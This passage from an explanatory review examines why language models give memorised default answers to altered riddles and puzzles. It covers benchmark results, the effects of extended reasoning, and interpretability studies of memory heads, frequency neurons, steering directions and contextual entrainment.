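In June 2026, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues ran a similar test in *The Riddle Riddle* with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In their version of the cowboy riddle, he arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, and they changed the day he leaves to Monday.

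Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used extended reasoning, in which a model writes a long reasoning trace before answering. The models therefore had little opportunity to recognise a riddle and then notice that it had been changed.

The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly, but only 50.7% of the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest drop, from 97.7% to 34.6%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 43.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%.

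Another language model classified the kind of reasoning in each answer, and a person checked a sample of 240. In 90.8% of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the tested model had looked for a trick. A model can do this without giving a memorised answer. For example, one genuine riddle asks what has keys but can't open locks, and the answer is a piano. Its altered version asks what has keys and can open locks. A model that replies "a piano" has given the memorised answer, whereas one that makes up a new pun has only defaulted to treating the question as a riddle.

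To find out how much memory contributed, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. All nine models could complete the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo.

They then compared how closely a model's continuation of a riddle matched the real text with how well the model did on both versions of that riddle. Better recall went with more success on the genuine riddle (an odds ratio of 1.43) and less success on the altered one (0.76). The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, and each ratio is the number that multiplies those odds when recall is one standard deviation higher. A ratio of 1.43 would raise an 85% chance of solving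 a genuine riddle to about 89%, and a ratio of 0.76 would lower a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle to about 43%.

This is some of the best evidence that memorised answers cause the errors, because the same memory helps with the genuine riddle and hurts with the altered one. If the models were simply better at some riddles than others, we would expect recall to go with success on both versions. The effect is small, though, compared with the 34-point gap between genuine and altered riddles. This may be partly because the test measures memory of the exact wording, and a model can have memorised the answer to a riddle without being able to reproduce the riddle word for word. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 reproduced only one of the 30 riddles almost exactly, yet it got about half of the altered versions wrong.

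A model can also remember a riddle without giving the old answer to an altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered more than twice as many altered ones correctly. This may partly be because Gemini was reasoning after all. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test of knowledge about Vietnam's administrative reform, turned reasoning off in its requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were sent through a reseller, but the model still reasoned on at least 79% of the items. It is unknown whether the same thing happened in the riddle study.

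Fascendini and colleagues also gave six items each to 100 adults, who showed the reverse pattern, answering 50.5% of the genuine riddles correctly and 80.5% of the altered ones. The researchers conclude that people reason more flexibly than the models do. But hardly any participants knew the riddles, and the researchers excluded the eight answers in which they did, so most participants had no memorised answer to fall back on. The result shows that the altered riddles are easy for people who haven't heard the originals, but leaves open how well people who know the originals would do.

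People may also have had a default of taking questions literally. They did so on 63% of all items, and a literal reading gives the right answer on the altered riddles. But a fixed habit can't explain the whole result, because people looked for a trick in 63.3% of the genuine riddles and only 11.6% of the altered ones.

### When the old answer is still reasonable

If the cowboy arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday, his horse could still be called Sunday. The old answer is unnecessary, but it doesn't contradict anything in the question. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the literal answers to the altered riddles. When they saw that some of the old answers still worked, they counted those as correct in their main results. Counting only the intended answers produced the same overall pattern.

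Neither way of scoring is ideal. Under the lenient one, a model can get a point by reciting the old answer, so the 50.7% may include memorised answers that happened to fit. The list of accepted answers also seems to have gaps. In one original riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, and the intended answer is that there are four people. But three people could also have one fish each with one left over, and the list doesn't include that answer.

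Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *PHANTOM RECALL* by narrowing the final question in 43 of their 149 altered puzzles, which they made from 25 originals. In one puzzle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting its fur wet. The usual answer is that the river was frozen, but the altered version is set on a hot, rainy day. Since a reader could think of several explanations, they changed the question to ask which is more likely, that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

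A model could also give the old answer because it treats the change as a typing error. If the user had written "Monday" by mistake, the old answer would be the helpful one. Calling the answer a fallback would be misleading in this case, because the output would depend on a guess about what the user wanted.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested this explanation with RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark that includes 158 pairs of text problems, mostly at primary-school level. In one pair, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour. In the original they drive towards each other, so they meet after 300/130 hours. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. Accuracy averaged 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. OpenAI's o1 fell from 86.1% to 29.9%, and DeepSeek-R1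 from 86.5% to 22.7%. Yan and colleagues chose originals that models could already solve, which makes the gap larger than it would be for a random set of problems.

Yan and colleagues then repeated the test, this time assuring the models that the problems were correct and telling them to follow the literal meaning. If the models had been correcting supposed typing errors, this should have removed most of the gap, but average accuracy on the altered problems rose by only about 5 percentage points. Some models improved more, such as o1, which rose from 29.9% to 41.0%. Assumed typing errors may therefore explain a minority of the old answers. The instruction also lowered accuracy on the original problems, where Gemini 2.0 Pro fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. Models often became too strict about ordinary language. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they objected that "fair" had not been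 defined.

Another default, treating a problem as solvable, shows up in the 32 altered text problems that have no solution. None of the nine models for which Yan and colleagues give detailed results identified them as unsolvable more than 14% of the time. A model may be relying on its memory of a particular puzzle and also on a base rate, since almost every textbook problem has a solution. With the instruction and one worked example of an unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 improved from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 only from 3% to 11%.

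### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning at length gives a model more chances to detect that a puzzle has changed, but also more chances to revert to the familiar version. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports cases of this reversion. One of its puzzles alters Fibonacci's problem about a pair of rabbits that multiply month after month. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so there is only ever one pair. A model answering without extended reasoning got this right, but a model using extended reasoning interpreted "permanently infertile" as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual growth.

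Jang and colleagues tested models on 80 altered puzzles, based on ten famous ones, and on 84 altered mathematics problems. They had a language model read the opening paragraphs of each response and judge whether they took account of the conditions in the question. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning passed this check 96% of the time but gave the right answer only 37% of the time, so failure to read the question doesn't explain most of its errors. If the reasoning traces reflect what happened, the model often started on the problem it had been given and then switched to the familiar one.

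Their measurements of the mathematics and puzzle traces fit this description. They compared each paragraph with a solution to the original problem and a solution to the altered one. Accuracy changed little until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped steeply. When the answer was wrong, such paragraphs also became more common as the trace went on. But similarity is a rough measure, since solutions to nearly identical problems share a lot of vocabulary.

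Stopping Qwen3-32B's reasoning early improved its score on altered problems but lowered it on the originals. On altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 29.6% when it could reason freely and 51.5% when Jang and colleagues cut off its reasoning after 2,000 tokens. On the original versions, the same limit reduced its score from 72.8% to 28.7%. Telling the model that the problems contained no typing errors, using three versions of the hint, raised its score on the altered problems to between 36.0% and 42.7%, so here too the typing-error explanation seems to account for only part of the effect.

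Other tests give a less negative picture of extended reasoning. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 short questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Most are not edited versions of famous puzzles, so they test everyday defaults more than memorised answers, but they also test whether extended reasoning helps. One has the same structure as the car-wash question and asks whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a rental car.

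The fairest comparison is between two versions of the same model, or two closely related models, with and without extended reasoning:

| Test | Model | Without extended reasoning (% correct) | With extended reasoning (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, puzzles | Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Jang and colleagues, puzzles | Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Jang and colleagues, puzzles | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 |
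| Jang and colleagues, puzzles | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Malek and colleagues, 64 puzzles | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53 | 36 |
| Yan and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.4 | 23.8 |
| Yan and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.8 | 25.1 |
| Tang | GPT-5.4 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Tang | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3 | 80.3 |

Extended reasoning made a large difference in only four of the nine rows, and in all four it made the model worse. Three of those rows use the same 80 puzzles, which are variations on only ten famous ones, so a model that keeps misreading one of the ten can lose many points. The size of the drop may therefore depend as much on the choice of puzzles as on the general effect of reasoning.

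Tang also reports that extended reasoning helped with some categories of question and hurt with others, and suggests that models can overthink, but the sample is too small to show this. Each category has five questions, and the published totals imply three answers per question, so a single answer changes a category's score by 6.7 points. Claude Opus 4.6's 20-point drop on questions about the scope of a word comes from three answers.

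Reasoning looks more helpful in comparisons between different models. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that o3, a reasoning model, solved 59.7% of their altered puzzles, while GPT-4o solved 29.5%. There were 48 puzzles that only o3 solved and three that only GPT-4o solved. In Unpuzzles, too, o3 had the highest score on the altered puzzles and the smallest drop. But o3 is a later model than GPT-4o and differs from it in other ways, so these results can't show that reasoning caused the higher scores. On present evidence, extended reasoning doesn't reliably stop a model from giving memorised answers, and in some models it makes them more likely.

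### Are newer models less affected?

Some newer models do much better than their predecessors. On Tang's questions, GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% without extended reasoning, compared with 39.7% for GPT-4o. On the altered riddles, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0%, compared with 47.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the newer model may have used extended reasoning.

In other comparisons, the newer model did no better. GPT-5.4 scored 43.3% on the altered riddles, slightly below GPT-4.1's 46.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6%, far below the 57.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model. Haiku could recite far fewer of the riddles and was also less accurate on the genuine ones. A more capable model may remember more puzzles, and so have more memorised answers to give when a puzzle is changed.

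None of these studies covers models released in the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6, so it is unknown whether the effect persists in the strongest current systems. Testing them on the existing altered puzzles would only partly answer the question, because those puzzles are now public and may be in the training data. A new model might solve the altered chameleon puzzle because it had memorised the new answer as well as the old one, so newly altered puzzles would be a better test.

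### Puzzles with a missing clue

Altered puzzles can reveal a memorised answer only when that answer is wrong for the altered version. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used a method that could also reveal correct memorised answers. They removed a piece of information needed to solve the puzzle but left its answer unchanged. A model that still answers correctly must have got the answer from somewhere other than the puzzle it was given.

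They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must work out the vocabulary and grammar to translate new sentences. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains the word *hoti*, which means "is". Two questions need that word, and a solver can't learn it without this example.

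Majmudar and Filatova gave each example in a puzzle a Question Damage Score, which is the number of questions that involve a word found only in that example. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example had a score above zero. They made one version of each puzzle without its highest-scoring example and another without an example chosen at random. Then they gave all versions to three models and told the models to write "N/A" whenever the examples didn't contain enough information.

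The models rarely abstained. Across the 106 shortened puzzles, GPT-5.4 never abstained on one whose full version it had answered, while Gemini 3 Flash did so on two and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21. Claude abstained about as often after a random deletion as after a damaging one, so it wasn't responding to the missing word in particular.

Majmudar and Filatova also showed the models the answer keys and asked whether the shortened puzzles still contained enough information to be solved. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well on a shortened version it had judged unsolvable as on the complete puzzle. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% on the complete puzzle to 90% on the shortened version.

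This looks like memory, since the puzzles and their answers are available online, but there are other explanations. The score treats each word as a single unit, so a solver might reconstruct a missing word from parts that appear in other examples. A model might also know something about the language, or guess well. Majmudar and Filatova don't decide between these explanations. Most of the comparisons also use the score for a whole puzzle, and a deletion may affect only two or three of its questions. Gemini could have got those wrong and made up for it on other questions, especially as each model attempted each version only once. Repeated attempts at just the questions that depended on the deleted example would give much stronger evidence that the model had answered from memory.

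## How does a default answer win inside the network?

When a model gives a memorised answer to a puzzle that no longer supports it, the puzzle's details may have contributed too little to the output, or they may have contributed as much as usual but been outweighed by the memorised answer. Researchers have found parts of networks that could be involved in either case, but mostly in small models and mostly without distracting text.

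### A model with two possible answers

Some invented numbers can illustrate the difference, though they don't describe any real network. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and one of them is the default. Let E, the evidence, be the support that the details of the problem give to the correct answer, and let B, the bias, be the network's standing preference for the default. If the default is wrong, the overall preference for the correct answer is E − B. If the default is right, it is E + B. The softmax function turns this preference into a probability:

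P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(E ± B)</sup>)

This is the formula from Meister and colleagues in another form, because taking logarithms turns their product of a fixed part and a contextual part into a sum. With a bias of 2, the probabilities are:

| Evidence for the correct answer | P(correct) if the default is wrong | P(correct) if the default is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (no distraction) | 0.95 | 0.999 |
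| 1 (distraction) | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 0 (no evidence left) | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Distraction removes the same amount of evidence in both columns. On the incongruent item, the probability of the correct answer falls from near certainty to about one in four. On the congruent item, it falls by less than five percentage points, so the disruption barely shows. If the program always picks the more probable answer, the disruption doesn't show at all on the congruent item, even when no evidence is left.

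Capture can lower the probability of the correct answer on a congruent item more than fallback can. A model that has lost all its evidence still gives the correct answer a probability of 0.88, because the bias supports it. But a distractor that adds 8 to the wrong answer's side would lower the total to −1 and the probability to 0.27, even with the evidence still at 5.

A distractor might instead strengthen the default without weakening the evidence. Raising the bias from 2 to 6 would reduce the correct answer's probability on the incongruent item to 0.27, just as the loss of evidence did. But it would make the model more confident on the congruent item, whereas losing evidence makes it less confident. The model's confidence in the answers it still gets right could therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

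The formula covers only two possible answers and the choice of a single token. Real questions usually have more possible answers, and a model that writes a long reasoning trace chooses thousands of tokens, which then become part of the evidence for the final answer.

### What a network predicts when its input is unfamiliar

If the evidence disappears and the bias remains, the network gives the same prediction whatever the input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call the best prediction of this kind the optimal constant solution. It is the constant prediction that minimises the average training loss. For N training examples with labels y<sub>i</sub> and a loss function L, it is

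f* = argmin<sub>f</sub> (1/N) Σ L(f, y<sub>i</sub>)

With cross-entropy loss, the negative-logarithm penalty used in pretraining, the optimal constant solution equals the label frequencies. If a share q of the labels are "yes" and the network gives "yes" the probability p every time, its average loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q. In the earlier example, where 70% of the answers were "yes", a constant prediction of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for 0.5 and 0.76 for 0.9. The same result holds for any number of labels.

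Kang and colleagues proposed that a network's predictions move towards the optimal constant solution as its inputs become less like the training data. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred photographs, or sketches for a network trained on photographs. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the original network's predictions generally were to the optimal constant solution.

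Seven of the eight datasets contain images, and the evidence from the eighth, which contains text, is weaker. Kang and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify Amazon reviews, and tested it on reviews by other customers. They kept only the reviews that the model misclassified, to make the test set more different from the training data. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the predictions closer to the label frequencies.

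Kang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside networks that classify images. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights and adds constants called biases, which don't depend on the input. Unfamiliar images produced numbers that were less well aligned with the weights, so the signal from the image became weaker in the later layers and the biases had more influence on the output. They then calculated what the network would predict if no signal reached one of the last layers, and the prediction was close to the optimal constant solution. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table above, where only the bias is left.

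The loss function can make the default a sensible one. In one experiment, networks learned to predict the reward for each action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of −3.5, so the best prediction that ignores the image favours abstaining. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while ordinary classifiers with the same options almost never abstained.

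Not every unfamiliar input had this effect. For a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the photographs moved the predictions towards the constant, but scattering stray pixels over them moved the predictions away from it, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. This error is more like capture, because the network treated irrelevant marks as evidence.

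Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, expect a network to revert to a constant where a softmax function limits its outputs, normalisation layers keep its internal numbers within bounds, and each input consists of many numbers. Without these features, a simple network that has learned to compute x² for values between −3 and 3 may instead continue beyond that range in a nearly straight line, predicting about 27 for x = 6, where the right answer is 36. Its error keeps growing as x increases.

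Modern language models have all three features, so on this account they are more likely to revert than to diverge. But softmax only keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, so a network can still give a wrong answer a very high probability. Kang and colleagues found that images designed to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions further from the optimal constant solution, even though the classifier used softmax.

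Rocha and colleagues add that reverting to a constant is in some respects more dangerous than diverging, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion. On a congruent item, the constant would be the correct answer, so it would arouse no suspicion.

None of these experiments tested distraction. Kang and colleagues altered the inputs themselves, whereas a distracted prompt still contains the whole problem and may be ordinary input for a model trained on long texts. Reversion could explain why some models drifted towards "False" in FLenQA if "False" is the more common answer to such questions in their training data, but we don't know whether it is.

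### Neurons that adjust for word frequency

For a language model, the labels are the next tokens, so the optimal constant solution is to predict the overall token frequencies that Meister and colleagues describe. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared these frequencies with the outputs of Pythia 410M, a small model whose training text is public. When the model was less confident about the next token, its probabilities tended to be closer to the overall frequencies.

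Stolfo and colleagues then searched the network's final layer for neurons (single units whose activity depends on the text) that influence how closely the output follows token frequency. They held one neuron at a time at its average activity and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated the measurement while keeping constant the part of the output that follows token frequency. For some neurons, this removed a substantial part of the effect, which shows that they act partly by making the output more or less like the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues call them token-frequency neurons and also found them in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

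When one of these neurons becomes more active, it moves the output towards the overall token frequencies by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. An output can therefore move towards the overall frequencies while the most common answer becomes less probable.

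The same study examined entropy neurons, which change a model's confidence, mainly by scaling all the scores up or down together, but rarely change its top choice. In the two-answer model, halving both the evidence and the bias on the incongruent item reduces the correct answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.82, but it remains the top choice. A fallback therefore requires the evidence to weaken relative to the bias, and a loss of confidence alone is not enough.

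Stolfo and colleagues used ordinary web text and repeated sequences, so their experiments don't show whether a distractor changes the activity of token-frequency neurons. Word frequency alone also can't explain a default answer, because the most frequent words in English include "the" and "of", which hardly ever answer a question. Something else in the network has to narrow the choice to plausible answers before frequency can make one of them more likely.

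### Heads that favour a memorised answer

Attention heads are the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has several, and researchers can strengthen, weaken or switch off individual heads to see what changes.

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used this method to study competition between memory and context. Their prompts stated something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Across almost 63,000 prompts, the model Pythia-1.4b gave the memorised answer (Warsaw) 43% of the time and the answer in the prompt (London) 26% of the time. It gave the memorised answer more often for countries that appeared more often in its training text. Larger models relied more on memory, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

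Yu and colleagues then calculated how much each head raised the score of the memorised city relative to the city in the prompt. They called heads that favoured the memorised city "memory heads" and heads that favoured the city in the prompt "in-context heads". When they multiplied one memory head's contribution by −0.7, which reverses it and shrinks it by 30%, memorised answers fell from 43% to 4% and answers from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%.

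Strengthening the memory head had a much smaller effect, raising memorised answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because other parts of the network also store facts, so adjusting attention may not be enough. The head was also specialised, promoting mostly geographical words. On questions about other subjects, such as which company made a product, the same change made both memorised answers and answers from the prompt less common, and invalid answers more common.

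These results seem to show a head that retrieves memorised answers, but a head could have the same effect by stopping the network from copying the prompt. Campregher, Chen and colleagues tested this possibility in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) by replacing the false statement in the prompt with a true one. Strengthening the heads should then have made the correct answer less common if they blocked copying in general, but should have made little difference if they blocked only falsehoods.

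Correct answers became less common when Campregher and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to the stated answer by ten. GPT-2 repeated the correct answer from the prompt less than 70% of the time. The larger model Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70%, and when it missed the answer, it usually produced "the" or "also".

Another of their results suggests that the GPT-2 heads contribute little to recall. With false statements in the prompt and the same tenfold increase, GPT-2 gave the correct answer 71% of the time when the question contained it, as in one about who developed the Apple A5 chip. Without that hint, GPT-2 was correct only 23% of the time, and 45% of its answers were neither the fact nor the falsehood. The difference was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, so that model may have been recalling more of the facts.

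Campregher and colleagues studied heads that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. They didn't retest the head that Yu and colleagues had changed, and that head may work differently. But their results show that a head can help a memorised answer win without retrieving it. In the two-answer model, such a head would reduce the support for the copied answer and leave the bias unchanged.

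Neither study tested distraction, since the added statement was always about the question itself. The prompts are more like altered puzzles, where a detail in the text also conflicts with what the model remembers. But to use the prompt in these experiments, the model only had to copy a word, while in an altered puzzle it has to work out what the changed detail implies.

### A direction between reasoning and recall

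Other researchers have looked for a more general setting that determines how much a model relies on memory. At each layer, a network represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the points produced by questions that mainly required reasoning, such as working out (5 + 2) × 3, with those produced by questions that mainly required recall, such as naming the capital of the United States. They subtracted the average point for recall questions from the average point for reasoning questions to get a direction, r.

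In the middle layers, this direction separated the two kinds of question across subjects and in both English and Chinese. Hong and colleagues also had GPT-4o score how much reasoning each question needed. In two of the models, questions with higher scores tended to lie further along the direction (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.75).

To test whether the direction affects the answers, they changed the network's internal state h while it was running:

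h′ = h + αr

A positive α moves the state towards the reasoning questions and a negative α moves it towards the recall questions. Hong and colleagues used positive values for reasoning tasks and negative values for recall tasks, and chose the size of the change on separate validation questions. These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers before and after the change:

| Model | Reasoning questions from MMLU-Pro | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Recall questions from MMLU-Pro |
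|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 |

The improvement ranged from less than one percentage point to more than fifteen. Moving the state towards recall could also correct an error. Llama 3 8B reasoned that a sound wave with four times the frequency travels at a quarter of the speed. After its state was moved towards recall, it correctly said that the speed stays the same. This example comes from 184 questions that the model had answered wrongly. It got 21% of them right after the change, but since it had got them all wrong before, changing its answers could not have lowered the score.

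The result most relevant to default answers comes from comparing GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers and other details. When Hong and colleagues pushed the four models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where a small push even improved it slightly. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K problems during training and could partly answer them from memory.

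If that is right, many of the original problems are congruent items, because the memorised answer is correct, while most of the versions with new numbers are incongruent. The two-answer model would then predict the difference in accuracy, because losing the same amount of reasoning does more harm when the default is wrong. However, the new versions may be harder, or the 100 chosen problems may differ from the rest of GSM8K. Counting how often the models gave the original problem's answer to a version with new numbers would help to show which explanation is right.

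Some further evidence suggests that reasoning and recall depend on different parts of a network. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports that switching off parts associated with recall sharply reduced accuracy on factual questions but left reasoning unaffected, and that switching off parts associated with reasoning had the opposite effect. The test used only 30 questions of each kind. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate the two kinds of question, but points out that studying a model at one stage can't show whether the direction stays the same after further training.

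Hong and colleagues changed the network's state directly rather than adding irrelevant text to the questions, so their experiments don't show that a distractor pushes a model towards recall, though it might.

### How words in the prompt become more likely

*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests distraction directly by putting a short text before a factual question. The paper uses the term "contextual entrainment" for a language model's tendency to give a token a higher probability simply because it has already appeared in the prompt. The tests covered GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters. For example, when the statement that bananas are white on the inside came before a question about the colour of the inside of a mango, "white" became more likely, although the correct answer was "orange".

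The effect occurred even when the added text was a single random word, such as "Promotion". Words that normally had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 became 10 to 100 times as likely. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so the meaning of the text also matters.

Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible in one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B. They used an automatic search for the smallest set of heads that would remove the effect when switched off. For questions about capital cities, the search found 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. A distracting city in the prompt ranked about 38th on average among the possible next tokens. The same city ranked about 1,757th when it wasn't in the prompt, and about 1,290th when it was in the prompt but the 36 heads were switched off. Switching them off had little effect on the model's other abilities.

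This is strong evidence that these heads help make a distracting word more likely. But the correct capital still ranked first on average in every condition, so the distractor usually didn't become the model's top choice in this test. The risk of a wrong answer was greater for some other facts, such as the colours of the insides of fruit, where the correct answer's score was on average only 0.97 higher than the distracting colour's. That gives the correct colour odds of less than 3 to 1 over the distracting one, so the wrong colour probably came first in some cases.

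Entrainment can also affect longer answers. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the irrelevant sentence "Paris is part of France" becomes a much more likely answer to a prompt about Tokyo, while the correct sentence about Tokyo becomes less likely.

It is less clear whether the same heads are responsible for every kind of fact. Niu and colleagues found between 30 and 110 heads for each kind, with only some overlap in what they did. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) notes that if each kind of fact has its own heads, reducing entrainment may require a new search for each kind.

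Contextual entrainment explains capture because it makes words from the distractor more likely, but one of those words can also be the default answer. If the story about the cousin's wedding mentions that the guests walked to the church, entrainment might make the word "walk" more likely. The advice to walk to the car wash for a gift card would then look just like a fallback.

Entrainment doesn't require the wrong answer to appear in the prompt, so a distractor may cause a wrong answer that it doesn't contain. In one example, Niu and colleagues told the model that the capital of Germany is Moscow, then asked for the capital of Nigeria. Moscow became the fourth most likely answer, but Berlin, which the prompt didn't mention, came second. After they switched off the 36 heads, Berlin fell to 53rd and Moscow to 68th.

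### From a distracted prompt to a default answer

Few studies trace how a distracted prompt leads to a default answer, and none of the experiments above does. Niu and colleagues come closest, because they added irrelevant text and then changed the network to find the cause of its effect. Irrelevant or random text also slightly lowered the correct answer's score in all their models except the instruction-tuned one. This might be the kind of evidence loss that leads to fallback. But probabilities depend on the differences between scores, and Niu and colleagues tracked the correct answer and the words involved in the distraction without separately tracking the model's default. If the default's score fell by the same amount, the correct answer would be as likely relative to the default as before.

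A more complete experiment would first identify the model's default, the answer it gives when there is no real problem to solve. It would then add distractors that don't suggest that answer, and measure how the scores of the correct answer and the default change from layer to layer. If the correct answer's score fell relative to the default's, restoring the internal state from an undistracted run should reverse the change. Using both congruent and incongruent items would show whether the same drop occurs when the final answer stays correct.

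Such an experiment would also need to include larger models. Niu, Stolfo, Yu, Hong and their colleagues all intervened in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and mostly studied short answers. In a model that reasons at length, a distractor might weaken the evidence early in the trace, and the model could then write many plausible steps towards the default. Analysing only the final token would show strong support for the default answer, because the trace would already contain that answer.

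## How often is the default answer also the right one?

An ordinary test records only whether each answer is correct, so it counts a default answer that happens to be right as a success. Altered puzzles reveal many default answers but few correct ones, because the alteration usually makes the default wrong.

Researchers don't seem to have directly measured how often a distracted model's default answer is also the right one. They could estimate the rate from the number of wrong answers, or search models' reasoning traces for correct answers with faulty working. Both methods need strong assumptions.

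### Estimating right defaults from wrong ones

Suppose that half the answers in a true/false test are "True", and that a model correctly works out a share g of the items. On the rest it always answers "False", and it is right about half the time. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = g + (1 − g)/2 = (1 + g)/2

In FLenQA, where the two labels are equally common, the models' average accuracy at 3,000 tokens was 0.68. The formula gives g = 0.36, so a model with this score would work out 36% of the items and default on the other 64%, getting half of those (32% of all items) right. So 32 of every 68 correct answers, or 47%, would be coinciding defaults.

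The result doesn't depend on the default being "False". If a model falls back equally often on both kinds of item, it gives about one right default for every wrong one. Right defaults therefore can't outnumber wrong answers, and the two are equal only if every wrong answer is a default.

Many of the wrong answers in FLenQA probably weren't defaults, so the true figure is probably below 47%. Levy and colleagues counted non-answers as wrong, for example, and a non-answer can't happen to be right. The models also made mistakes on the shortest inputs, where average accuracy was 0.92. GPT-3.5, answering without written steps, got about a quarter of the short logical-rule questions wrong. If 8% of the items still went wrong for the same reasons at 3,000 tokens, wrong defaults would make up at most 24% of the items, and at most 24 of every 68 correct answers, or 35%, would be defaults that happened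 to be right. If the models also failed to answer another 10% of the items (an invented figure), that maximum would fall to 21%. Only some of the five models drifted towards one label, so the average may combine models that defaulted often with models that rarely did.

The 0.68 is also out of date. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) gives the scores of later models on the 3,000-token part of FLenQA. Treating every wrong answer as a default gives the highest share of coinciding defaults that the formula allows:

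| Model | Accuracy (%) | Highest share of coinciding defaults among correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five original models | 68 | 47 |
| Phi-4 | 82.0 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 10 |
| o3-mini | 96.8 | 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97.7 | 2 |

High accuracy is reassuring here only because the labels are balanced. If a share q of the items is congruent, the formula becomes

accuracy = g + q(1 − g)

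Suppose "False" is the correct answer to 90% of the items. A model that works out half of them and answers "False" to the rest will score 95%, and 47% of its correct answers will be defaults that happen to be right. Many everyday questions are probably like this, because an answer often becomes a default by being right most of the time. For example, a model that always recommended walking to places 50 metres away would seldom be wrong, even if it never considered the errand.

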